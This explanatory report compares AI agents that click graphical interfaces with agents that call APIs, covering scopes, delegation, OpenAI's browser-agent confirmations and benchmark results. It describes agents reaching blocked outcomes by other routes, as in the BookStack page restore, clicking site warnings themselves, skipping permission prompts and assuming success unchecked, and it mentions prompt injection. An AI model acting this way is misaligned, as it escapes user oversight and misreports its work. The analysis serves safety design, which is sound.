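# Safety trade-offs between agents that click interfaces and agents that call APIs

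## Two ways for an agent to act on software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents can use applications to book meetings, edit files and place orders, and they can do so through two kinds of interface. Most applications have a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that people use. Many also have an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that other programs can send. A GUI agent reads screenshots or a description of the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls. An API agent sends structured requests with named operations and parameters.

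Whether an agent clicks through an interface or calls an API affects how much it can do beyond its task and how easily a person can notice when something goes wrong. The choice also matters to the provider, the company that runs the website, app or API. A provider can allow some labelled requests from a known program and refuse others. Clicks from a user's browser are harder to sort because they may come from the user rather than an agent.

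*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both routes with the same task, scheduling a one-hour meeting for "LLM Agent" in Google Calendar at 4:00 PM on March 8.

### One meeting, booked twice

A GUI agent runs in a loop, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for screen control by its Claude models, describes. The developer's program sends Claude the task and 17 possible actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. Claude responds with one or more actions to perform. The program performs them on a real or virtual computer and sends back the results, including any screenshot as an image. This repeats until Claude responds without an action or the loop reaches a limit the developer has set. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide to the same kind of feature in its GPT models, describes essentially the same loop in five steps.

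To add the meeting, the agent might open Google Calendar in a browser, find March 8 and click the space at 4:00 PM. It types a title, checks that the end time is 5:00 PM and clicks the save button. It sends each click as a position, such as "left click at 512, 742", measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, and never sends an instruction to create an event. The effect of a click depends on what is at that position when the click lands. The agent can check that the meeting was added by taking a final screenshot and examining it, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

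The API agent sends one request. According to Google's *Events* reference page, the request names a calendar and must contain a start and an end; nearly everything else is optional. With the year and a Pacific time zone filled in for illustration, its body looks like this:

```
{
  "summary": "LLM Agent",
  "start": { "dateTime": "2025-03-08T16:00:00-08:00" },
  "end":   { "dateTime": "2025-03-08T17:00:00-08:00" }
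}
```

Google Calendar creates the event and returns a record of it. The record includes a link that a person can open and an ID that the agent can use later to change only this event. No calendar page appears on a screen while this happens.

The optional parts of the request can have large effects. If the agent lists attendees and sets `sendUpdates` to "all", Google notifies every guest. The agent can also choose the event's ID. Google's *Create events* guide recommends this to protect against duplicates when Google has created the event but a later failure makes the request look unsuccessful. A GUI agent in the same position has to check the calendar before it clicks again.

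### Where the authority comes from

Neither agent has its own right to access the calendar. The GUI agent works inside the user's session, the logged-in state of their browser or app, so it can normally do whatever the user can. OpenAI tells developers to treat this access as a security boundary, because computer use lets an agent reach the same sites, forms and workflows as a person.

An API agent presents a token, a credential that lets software call an API without the user's password. A token can carry limits and an expiry date, and someone can revoke it. The limits take the form of scopes. A scope is a named set of operations or data, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists 17 of them for Calendar alone, and any one of four is enough to book the meeting:

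| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| calendar | Reading, changing and sharing every calendar the user can reach, and deleting calendars permanently |
| calendar.events | Reading and editing events on all the user's calendars |
| calendar.events.owned | Reading, adding, changing and deleting events on calendars the user owns |
| calendar.app.created | Making secondary calendars and managing the events on them |

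Least privilege is the principle that an actor should hold only the authority its task needs. None of the four scopes fully meets it, because each lets the agent alter events as well as add them, and none confines it to one event or to March 8. The choice of scope still matters, because an agent with the calendar scope can delete a whole calendar or share one with a stranger, which calendar.events.owned does not allow.

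Developers often have reasons to request broad access. Google advises them to choose the narrowest scope possible, but in its guide to creating events, it instructs them to set the full calendar scope. Cronofy, a company that connects other firms' software to calendars, tells customers that it needs the full scope to create calendars and to set an event's web link. That scope also permits deleting calendars, so Google's consent screen lists deletion, although Cronofy has no code that deletes a calendar. Anyone else who obtained the token could still use it to delete calendars.

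The difference between the two kinds of authority is easier to see as two sets. Write R(u) for everything that user u can do when logged in, and P(s) for everything that scope s permits. Then the agents can do the following:

GUI agent in u's session: R(u)

API agent with u's token and scopes s₁ to sₙ: R(u) ∩ (P(s₁) ∪ … ∪ P(sₙ))

The union is needed because an agent can combine its scopes. An agent with one scope for reading calendars and another for sending mail can mail out the contents of a calendar, which neither scope allows alone. The intersection with R(u) follows Google's wording of its Calendar scopes, which cover calendars the user can already access. An ordinary token like this gives the agent no more access than the user has, and usually much less. The session, by contrast, often covers email and files as well as the calendar, because one login opens all of them.

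Domain-wide delegation removes the limit to one user. With this Google feature, a company's administrator can let a service account, an account that belongs to a program and not to a person, reach the data of the company's users without asking each of them for consent. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* gives a calendar example: an internal app that adds events to users' calendars. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* advises companies to avoid the feature where they can, and warns that scopes restrict the types of data the account can access but not the users it can impersonate. For a set of users V, the agent's authority becomes a union over people as well:

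API agent with domain-wide delegation: the union, over every v in V, of R(v) ∩ (P(s₁) ∪ … ∪ P(sₙ))

Suppose a company of 500 people gives a booking agent such an account, with the single scope calendar.events. The agent can now edit events on all 500 people's calendars. An agent that clicks inside one ordinary employee's session can reach that employee's calendar, whatever colleagues have shared, and perhaps the employee's email. The token therefore gives access to fewer kinds of data than the session does, but for far more people.

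A company can also shrink the session's set. OpenAI recommends using an isolated browser and blocking all sites and actions that aren't on an approved list. The company could also give the agent its own account that can open one shared calendar, so R(u) would contain little else.

Both formulas count permitted operations, but an agent can combine those operations into a result that nobody listed. In an experiment in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), an agent had to return a page in BookStack, a documentation system, to an earlier revision. BookStack's GUI has a feature for this, but its API does not. The agent reached the same end state by rewriting the page through ordinary edit requests. The paper concludes that designers cannot safely rely on the GUI as a barrier when a callable API is beneath it.

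### Forms in between

A GUI agent can work from more than screenshots. Browsers and operating systems maintain accessibility trees, which are structured descriptions of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen, mainly for use by screen readers. An agent can use one to select a button by name instead of clicking a coordinate. The browser tool in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* reads a web page's structure alongside the screenshot. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that such structure allows greater precision when an application supplies it reliably. Using it doesn't change the agent's authority, because the agent still acts inside the same session.

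A connector is a packaged link between an agent and a service's API. A calendar connector, for example, might offer one tool for adding an event and another for listing events. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models. The standard also creates a convenient place to check an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), researchers built a proxy, a program that sits between agent and connector and applies rules to each request before forwarding it. Their proxy classified tools by name, description and input format. The connector supplies all three, so a compromised connector could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

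Some API agents have no narrow tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested an agent with a single tool that could send any authenticated request to a platform's API. It closed nearly all of the performance gap between agents with narrow tools and agents with a full command line. This result is a problem for least privilege because it gives developers a reason to build agents whose requests are limited only by their tokens.

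Agents can also act through shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes shell access as all-or-nothing, whereas MCP allows control by tool and by user. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) identifies command injection as another danger, in which an attacker inserts text into a command and the computer runs it. A shell agent usually has the rights of the user account that started it, so its authority is similar to a GUI agent's, though one command can do the work of many clicks.

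Other agents use both routes. UFO, a Microsoft system that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, calls an application's API where one exists and clicks through the interface where none does. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which a main model makes a structured call and a smaller model on the device then clicks through the app to complete the task. A reviewer who reads only the structured call could easily miss that the work took place inside a logged-in session.

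### Better security against better visibility

Zhang and colleagues rate API agents higher on security. A developer can protect each API operation separately, with its own authentication, access rules and rate limit. A GUI agent may accidentally reach parts of an interface that perform privileged or destructive operations, and security policies are hard to enforce on mouse and keyboard input. They rate GUI agents higher on transparency. An API agent works in the background, and users typically see the outcome without knowing which operations produced it. Users can watch a GUI agent's clicks and typing as they happen, and intervene or make adjustments.

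Zhang and colleagues argue from the design of the two kinds of agent. They did not attack any agents or test whether people watching an agent notice its mistakes. Both ratings also rest on assumptions that can fail. The security rating assumes narrow access, which does not hold for the company with 500 calendars.

The transparency rating assumes that someone is watching and can keep up, but Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model return several actions at once, with a screenshot only at the end. Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action runs, because a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn. Chen and colleagues describe clicks as easy to interrupt but hard to replay meaningfully afterward, and programmatic actions as easier to log and replay but often harder to roll back safely. They also distinguish how detailed an action is from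 how much authority it carries, since a click is a very small action but can still confirm a deletion.

Much therefore depends on the particular system, and five questions bring out the differences:

- What can someone grant? For the meeting, the choice runs from one employee's whole session to a scope for events on that employee's own calendars.
- What can people see, during the work and afterwards? An audit log is a record of who did what and when. An entry that reads "event created" is more use to a reviewer than a pair of coordinates, but only if the log also shows that an agent made the request.
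- What can someone catch before it takes effect? A permission prompt is a request by the agent's own software that the user approve an action. A site confirmation is a check that the application shows its human users, such as "Delete this project?", and an API request may never pass through it. Such checks matter most under indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, to make it act against its user.
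- What can someone stop once it has begun? The blast radius is the amount of harm an erroneous or hijacked agent can do before it is stopped. A sequence of clicks leaves some time to step in, while a single request may finish before anyone reacts.
- What can someone revoke? A user can cancel an agent's token and keep working. If the agent shares the user's session, ending the session logs the user out as well.

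## OpenAI's browser agent: watching and confirming actions on a screen

A GUI agent is easier to oversee only if somebody watches it and can step in. OpenAI designed its first browser agent, Operator, to be supervised this way. Users had to approve certain actions and stay at the screen while it used certain sites, and OpenAI published tests of how reliably the agent asked for approval. Later versions can work for hours on remote computers while the user does something else, so they also show how oversight changes when the user isn't watching.

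### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers the product's risks and safety tests, describes a GUI agent that could order groceries, book reservations and buy tickets. Operator used its own browser and a model based on GPT-4o. That May, in an addendum to another system card, OpenAI (2025) announced a replacement based on o3 and gave new test results.

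ChatGPT agent followed on July 17, 2025, and took over Operator's functions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a visual browser like Operator's, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive, so OpenAI's browser agent was now partly an API agent.

ChatGPT agent has since closed as well. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which launched on July 9, 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). ChatGPT Work can use websites through a cloud browser on a remote computer, a browser built into the desktop app, or the user's own Chrome. In Chrome, it can act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. OpenAI also offers dots,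 assistants that run continuously. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, each dot works on its own virtual computer in the cloud and can use more than 4,000 apps through plugins.

### How the agent stops for the user

Before Operator's launch, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. The agent had to ask the user before sending an email, deleting a calendar event or completing a purchase. It had to refuse some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks.

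One of OpenAI's examples is a request to delete every email under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications. With ChatGPT agent's controls, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens Gmail in its remote browser and reaches the login page. It pauses and asks the user to take over. The system captures no screenshots while the user is in control, which helps to keep the password from the model.
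2. The user hands control back. Because the browser is now logged in to an email account, watch mode begins. If the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation, the agent pauses.
3. The agent finds the label and selects the messages. It stops before deleting them, describes in the chat what it is about to do, and asks whether to proceed.
4. The user agrees, and the agent clicks the delete button.

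The question in the chat is a permission prompt, which OpenAI calls a confirmation. Watch mode is cruder because it responds to inactivity, and a person can keep a page open and move the mouse without following what the agent does.

OpenAI has changed how it handles logins and payments several times. When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could not log in or pay, and a task stopped if a site required either. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure sign-in form. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address. The username and password then go directly to the remote browser and are not shown to the agent's model. For purchases by dots, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a wallet that hides the card details from the dot and the shop, and the user approves every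 purchase.

These arrangements protect the password and the card number, but they do not limit what the agent can do once the user is logged in. The cloud browser keeps the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

### What the system cards measured

To find out how often Operator made harmful mistakes, OpenAI gave a version without safeguards 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

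- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

The test used only 100 prompts, so the rate of serious mistakes is uncertain. Even if the prompts were a fair sample of what people ask for, five serious mistakes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The test also did not cover later models, which may make fewer mistakes or different ones.

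OpenAI then tested the permission prompts on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The measure was recall: of the times when the agent should ask, how often it does. Average recall was 92%. If every task counted equally, the agent failed to ask on about 49 of them. OpenAI repeated the test for the next two agents, and its figures for the same models changed between publications:

| Model | January 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
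|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, based on o3 | – | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | – | – | 91.0% |

Each older model scores lower in the July column than it did in May, so the fall from 94% to 91.0% is weak evidence that ChatGPT agent asked less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also considers 91.0% an underestimate because of limitations in the evaluation.

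The results were better for the most consequential actions. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100.0% of both financial transactions and changes to permissions on things like shared documents, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases alongside these percentages. It also checked by hand eight tasks with a high risk of revealing private data, and the agent passed all eight. The test was small enough that an agent that failed 31% of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in 20.

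ChatGPT agent, however, did worse than Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. It refused 89% of them, compared with 92% for the first Operator and 98% for the version based on o3.

Recall also doesn't account for unnecessary confirmation requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users might soon approve requests without reading them. A request prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake. OpenAI states that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's errors by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that number. The figure is close to the 92% recall, as it would be if users caught nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm.

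Let r be the chance that the agent asks before a mistaken action, and c the chance that the user, once asked, spots the mistake. Then:

Share of mistakes that go through = 1 − rc

With r at 0.92, 8% of mistakes go through if the user spots every mistake in the confirmation prompts, and 54% go through if the user spots only half of them. OpenAI's tests of confirmations estimate r, but they did not show the prompts to users to estimate c. The claim of easier oversight depends on c.

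### What a person can see on the screen

Following a GUI agent takes considerable work. Sherwood News reports that in OpenAI's own demonstrations, Operator needed 146 steps to find the amount of a refund for a canceled order and 152 to take a grammar quiz. Futurism quotes an early user who found Operator "simply too slow" and complained that it did not ask for help when it clearly needed to. This is one person's complaint, and the product has changed since, but it describes a real difficulty with supervision, because a slow agent gives the user time to intervene but also a reason to stop watching.

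Checking where an agent clicks doesn't catch every mistake. In one of OpenAI's tests of Operator, the agent had to find a genome record in a public archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time. Someone checking only its navigation would have missed these errors, because catching them required comparing the answer with the page letter by letter. The same weakness affected Bitcoin addresses and passwords used by software, which the agent tended to read off the screen instead of copying and pasting them.

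A screen can also show a click without showing everything it changes. In the request to delete the GitHub notifications, for example, the label may cover thousands of messages, but a mailbox normally lists only some of them at a time. The user sees a page of ticked boxes and a message from the agent that it has selected everything. The user can't tell from that view whether an important email has the same label. A person doing the job by hand would have the same limited view, but would know which emails they meant to keep.

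Someone watching the screen has advantages over someone who sees only an API agent's result. The watcher can spot a wrong recipient in a draft before the agent sends it, or the wrong dish in the basket. If the agent wanders into account settings during a shopping task, the user can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about APIs, because the mistake is familiar and appears in a form people already know how to read. Of the five serious errors in Operator's test, those involving the email, the reminder and the food order would have been visible to an attentive user.

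### Work that continues after the user leaves

Operator's watch mode paused the agent when its user left, but OpenAI says a task in the cloud browser can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The task pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or approval. OpenAI suggests using the browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. Its guide to the cloud browser describes permission prompts and takeovers but doesn't mention watch mode. A similar rule may still apply on certain sites, but continuous watching is no longer the norm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* presents ChatGPT Work as an agent that stays with a project for hours and completes the smaller steps on its own.

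Several jobs can also run at once. Five tasks the length of the refund demonstration would produce more than 700 steps, and nobody could follow them all as they happened. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes an activity view that lists what the agent is doing, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and lets users stop a task. The list helps users find the job that needs attention, but it doesn't show them each action.

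A remote agent can still ask for permission and wait for an answer, but its requests are harder for the user to judge. A user who gets a request to book a flight on a phone hours later, without having watched the agent compare three options, has to rely on what the prompt contains. In the July version of its cloud browser guide, OpenAI told users to check the website, the recipient, the item, the date, any price and the proposed action before approving. Much of that information comes from the agent's own description. If the agent has misread a date, its question will probably repeat the wrong date, and the user will find out only by opening the page.

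At this point, the GUI agent has lost much of its advantage, because an API agent can send a prompt to a phone just as well, and its prompt can be more exact. The software can hold a request before sending it and display its actual contents, such as the calendar, start time and guest list. If the user approves, the software sends exactly that request. A GUI agent's next action is a click at some position on a page, so its prompt has to describe what the click is expected to do. In its guidance on using the cloud browser safely, OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin where one supports the task.

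OpenAI has also changed which actions require the user's confirmation. For Operator, the rule covered actions that "affect the state of the world", such as purchases and emails. The current guide covers actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. A small, reversible change, such as relabeling an email, fits the older wording better than the newer one. In its December 2026 announcement about dots, OpenAI says a dot is now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. Fewer repeated questions could make people read the remaining ones more carefully, but the agent then has to judge whether earlier permission covers its next action.

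Users can tell the agent where to stop. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026) cites an OpenAI example request that tells the agent to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting". The user then reads the completed form and submits it. This uses the visible interface well, since the form displays everything it will send. But this check depends on the agent following the instruction, because the session would let it submit the form.

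Handing control to a person also fails as a safeguard when the controls don't respond. In a test for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the cloud browser sometimes asked the reviewer to take over while its interface was frozen.

### When the agent answers the site's own warning

A site confirmation such as "Delete this project?" works by interrupting the person who clicked, which gives them a moment to notice that they chose the wrong project. It often names the project so that they can check.

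A GUI agent sees the same box and can click "OK" itself. If it has already decided that deleting the project is part of its task, it treats the box as just another step. The site then receives a confirmation that no person gave. The provider may not be able to tell, because the click came from the user's session.

The warning can still give the agent new information. An agent that set out to delete "Test" may stop when the warning says "Production". The warning also comes from the provider, which knows what the button will do, while the agent that writes a permission prompt may be mistaken. The two work best together, with the agent showing the user the warning unchanged and clicking only after the user agrees. OpenAI's agents can approximate this if they prompt the user at the right moment and the page is available to inspect. But if the agent fails to ask, as it did in about 8% of cases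 in Operator's test, only the agent reads the warning.

### What a later reviewer can find

Someone who didn't watch ChatGPT agent work could review the record afterward, because OpenAI kept the browsing history and screenshots with the conversation until the user deleted it. The screenshots show what was on the screen when the agent acted, such as a price, the name in an address field or a misleading message. A log of API requests would not contain these details. If the agent emailed the wrong person, a screenshot of the draft could show whether it mistyped the address or chose the wrong contact.

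Screenshots are less useful for working out what changed. If an agent removes the labels from hundreds of emails, a screenshot taken afterward shows a mailbox with fewer labels, but not which emails lost them. A log of API calls could identify each email, and someone would need that information to restore the labels.

The record also has gaps. The system stores no screenshots during a takeover, which is appropriate for passwords but also omits anything else the user did before returning control. In July 2026, OpenAI listed a fault that could leave the final screenshot blank even though the task had been completed, and told users to check the result before trying again. A user who assumed from the blank screenshot that the task had failed might send the same request for a quote twice.

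The larger problem was for companies, many of which use OpenAI's Compliance API to export records of what employees do in ChatGPT. The export included conversations that involved ChatGPT agent tasks, but OpenAI stated that it left out the agent's individual actions, both on the virtual computer and in requests to apps. A compliance officer could read an employee's request to tidy a shared folder and the agent's summary of the work, but could not see the clicks or API calls that carried it out. For this reviewer, it therefore made no difference whether the agent used a GUI or an API. An ordinary user could also delete the conversation and its screenshots, although companies could set their own retention rules.

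### A page restored without the restore button

Watching the screen, approving prompts and reading site confirmations all depend on the agent acting through the interface. In *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, an agent restored an old BookStack page through ordinary edit requests, without using the interface.

The experiment used ten open-source applications, including BookStack, and 78 tasks. The agent received a goal in ordinary language and a reference to the application's API. It could act only by sending requests through a tool that logged every call. The researcher judged success by checking the application's API and querying its database directly, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

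Some tasks served as controls because they involved features that existed only in the GUI, so an agent restricted to the API should fail them. The BookStack task was one of these until the database check found the page's old text in place. The researcher then removed it from the controls because the task had proved possible through the API.

The reasoning applies well beyond BookStack. Write x for the present state of an application and A for the set of operations an agent may call. Let Reach(A, x) be every state that the agent can produce from x by using those operations in any order, as often as it likes. Suppose the designers want to keep the agent from producing state y, and leave out of the API the one button that leads there directly. That works only if:

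y ∉ Reach(A, x)

In BookStack, the agent could edit pages, and editing can give a page any text, so it could return a changed page to its old text without the restore operation. Leaving out that operation only made this less convenient. A warning on the restore button would not have stopped the agent either, and the application might well record the change as an ordinary edit, which a reviewer looking for restored pages could miss.

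The result is weak evidence of how often this happens because it concerns only one task. The agent held administrator credentials, and the missing operation was a gap in the API, not a deliberate safeguard. The other 19 controls held for all three models in the experiment. But the researcher had told the agents to report that they could not do a task if no documented operation would accomplish it, and an agent with freer instructions might have found more workarounds. In some failed attempts, agents fetched the application's machine-readable list of API operations to look for others they could use. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* therefore treats the finding as a structural risk and does not estimate how common it is.

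A safeguard that applies to both kinds of agent has to be enforced where the application makes the change. The server could require a second person's approval before anyone replaces a protected page, whether the request came from a button or an API call. The paper's survey of 30 products suggests that few APIs have such controls. Of 1,143 capabilities with at least partial API access, 134 (11.7%) received the top score for control, which covers human confirmation, recovery procedures and audit trails. Another 490 offered at most limited credentials and did not label risky operations. GitHub was among the exceptions, with approval workflows and finely divided scopes in its API. The scores are a rough guide, because they come from expert coding of public documentation and no measure of agreement between independent coders was published.

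In the ChatGPT desktop app's browser, the agent can now bypass the visible page by using site tools, which are functions that a website makes available to it directly. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that these tools may do things the page does not offer, and that they bring new risks of data theft and prompt injection. OpenAI applies the same permission prompts to them as to other browser tasks, and the app lists the tools that ChatGPT has used. A user who watches only the page may have no button or form to look at when a site tool runs.

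## Misclicks and rejected calls: experiments on how each kind of agent errs

The software that receives an agent's API request can catch some of the agent's mistakes, though a person may have no page to watch. A click gives that software less to check, but the next page may make the mistake obvious. Suppose a shop's support agent has to refund a customer $25.00 for the late delivery of a $3,000 order, but refunds $2,500 instead.

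### A $25 refund that becomes $2,500

The mistake is easy to make through an API. Some payment APIs take amounts in cents, so 2500 means $25.00, while others take dollars. An agent that confuses the two might send this request to an API that expects dollars:

```
{
  "payment": "P-1042",
  "amount": 2500,
  "currency": "USD",
  "reason": "late delivery"
}
```

The server checks the request against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a request must have and the type of value each can hold. Suppose the schema requires the amount to be a number above zero. If the agent sent "twenty-five dollars", the server would reject the request and no money would move. It would return an error code, such as 400 for a malformed request, usually with a message that names the faulty field. But 2500 passes, because the schema doesn't include what the shop owes this customer.

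The server can also apply the shop's own rules, such as rejecting any refund larger than the payment. That rule wouldn't stop the $2,500 refund, because the customer paid $3,000. Requiring a manager's approval for refunds above $100 would stop it, but would still let through a $52 refund from an agent that had swapped the digits of $25.

Many APIs offer further protection:

- A dry run checks a request and returns the expected result without carrying it out. Here, it would show a refund of $2,500.00, and someone or something would still have to notice that the amount is wrong.
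- An idempotency key is a unique label that protects against duplicates, as a chosen event ID does in Google Calendar. If the agent resends the refund with the same key, the server returns the first result without paying again. An agent that invents a new key for the second attempt loses this protection.
- A version check compares the version of a record that the agent read with the current one. If a colleague has refunded the customer in the meantime, the numbers differ and the server refuses the request.

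On the shop's website, the agent opens the order, clicks "Refund" and types 25.00. Suppose the field drops the decimal point and contains 2500. A well-designed page then shows the message "Refund $2,500.00 to card ending 4421?" The agent can read this in a screenshot and go back, and a person watching can stop the refund. But if the agent sends the typing and the remaining clicks as one batch, the refund may go through before anyone has seen the total.

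The final click also makes the page send a request to the shop's server, which can apply the same rules it applies to API requests. The page may include an idempotency key or version number, but the agent usually can't tell from the screen whether it does.

| Mistake | Through the API | Through the web page |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the amount in words | The type check rejects it | The field or the server rejects it |
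| It refunds $2,500 on a $40 payment | The server rejects it if it compares the two amounts | The server rejects it if it compares the two amounts |
| It refunds $2,500 on a $3,000 payment | The server accepts it, but a dry run would show the amount | The server accepts it, but the page may show the total first |
| It refunds $25 to the wrong customer | The server accepts it | The server accepts it, but the page may show the customer's name |
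| It repeats a refund after losing the reply | The server pays once if the agent reuses the key | The outcome depends on how the shop built the page |
| It repeats a colleague's refund | The server refuses if the request includes an outdated version number | The outcome depends on how the shop built the page |

Validation therefore catches requests that are malformed or break a written rule, but it can't catch a permitted request that differs from what the user wanted.

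### How a click goes wrong

A GUI agent can misunderstand the page and choose the wrong control, such as "Cancel order" instead of "Refund item". It can also choose "Refund item" but get the coordinates slightly wrong and click "Cancel order" beside it. In both cases, the server receives the same valid request to cancel the order.

Timing causes another kind of error. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, includes a hotel booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked. Chen and colleagues describe such a delay as a time-of-check/time-of-use failure, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. An API's version check guards against this kind of change, but a click at screen coordinates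 has no equivalent.

An agent can also misread what happened after its click. If the refund page looks the same after the click, the agent may assume the refund went through when the server never received it. It may instead assume the click failed and click again, which could send a second refund. Comparing screenshots doesn't always show whether the click worked. In Desktop-Delta Bench, a test of whether models understand what changed from one step to the next, the best result was an exact match in 65.1% of cases, according to the website Live in the Future.

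Most benchmarks check only the final result, which hides where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether agents met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, an older benchmark that checks the end state. The agents' failures included misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the current subgoal.

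Zhang and colleagues argue that small errors compound because a GUI agent needs many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent never recovers from an error, then:

Chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. Those step counts are roughly the averages for the original OSWorld and for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, respectively. Real agents can correct themselves, so this calculation exaggerates the decline. An API agent may need only one call for the same job, which gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. But Chen and colleagues point out that each call can carry more authority, which makes each mistake more consequential.

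### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

These arguments suggest that structured access should be more reliable. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The tasks included naming audio tracks in Audacity and building diagrams in draw.io. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired outcome, started both agents from the same state and checked the results with the same program. An agent passed a task only if it satisfied every check.

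The GUI agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts. The other agents worked from a command line with "skills" from CLI-Anything, a project that packages an application's functions as commands. They were instructed in their prompts not to edit the files directly. Like API agents, they used named operations, but they ran on a local desktop, so the experiment doesn't test tokens or scopes.

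| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5, original skills | – | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, augmented skills | – | 69.3% |

The best GUI agent beat the best command-line agent with its original skills, 59.1% to 48.2%, even though the command-line agent used a newer and stronger model. When the same model used both interfaces, it passed roughly two or more times as many tasks through the GUI as through the command line.

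Much of the difference came from missing commands. Zhou and colleagues found that the original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of individual checks. They then had GPT-5.5 add and repair commands until the skills could satisfy every check, which raised the pass rate to 69.3%. They treat that figure as an upper bound because the repairs used information from the checking program, which a developer preparing an agent for unknown work wouldn't have.

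A complete set of commands isn't enough, since the agent passed only 69.3% of the tasks even though its skills could now produce every result that the checks required. Its pass rate on web tasks stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 working through the screen, and its scores for documents and spreadsheets fell.

The best GUI agent's results varied less across the 12 kinds of work (42.9% to 88.2%) than those of GPT-5.5 with the original skills, which ranged from 9.8% on graphics debugging to 100% on game development. With these skills, GPT-5.5 did well on some diagrams because it could add labeled shapes and connections directly. On one of these, a four-page diagram, the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished.

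Clearer instructions made the GUI agent faster but barely raised its pass rate. On 176 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5.4 which menus to open, which dialogs to confirm and in what order to act. Its average time per task fell from 397 to 315 seconds, and its pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or about one more task. It still had to find the controls and keep track of what it had done.

Other comparisons have mixed results. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that GUI agents passed more of 343 shared tasks than a command-line agent that could also run its own scripts. This isn't independent support for Zhou and colleagues' result, because they adapted their tasks from that project. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents beat every GUI agent on 45 phone tasks by 27 to 47 percentage points on average, with about half as many steps. The researchers chose those tasks, such as filtering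 records by several conditions and adding up rows, to suit the command line.

Structured access is therefore not always more reliable, but these results don't show that clicking is generally more reliable either. Zhang and colleagues argued for APIs only where the endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, are well defined. The experiments show how much that condition matters, because an agent can fail at a job that any user could do with a few clicks if a developer hasn't built the operation it needs.

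### Which failures anyone would notice

A failure does less damage if it is obvious. In one task in GUI vs. CLI, an agent had to relabel four objects in FreeCAD, a design program. The command-line tool couldn't read the file and returned an error. The agent looked for another command, found none and reported that it couldn't do the task. The objects kept their old labels, but the user would know to relabel them by hand.

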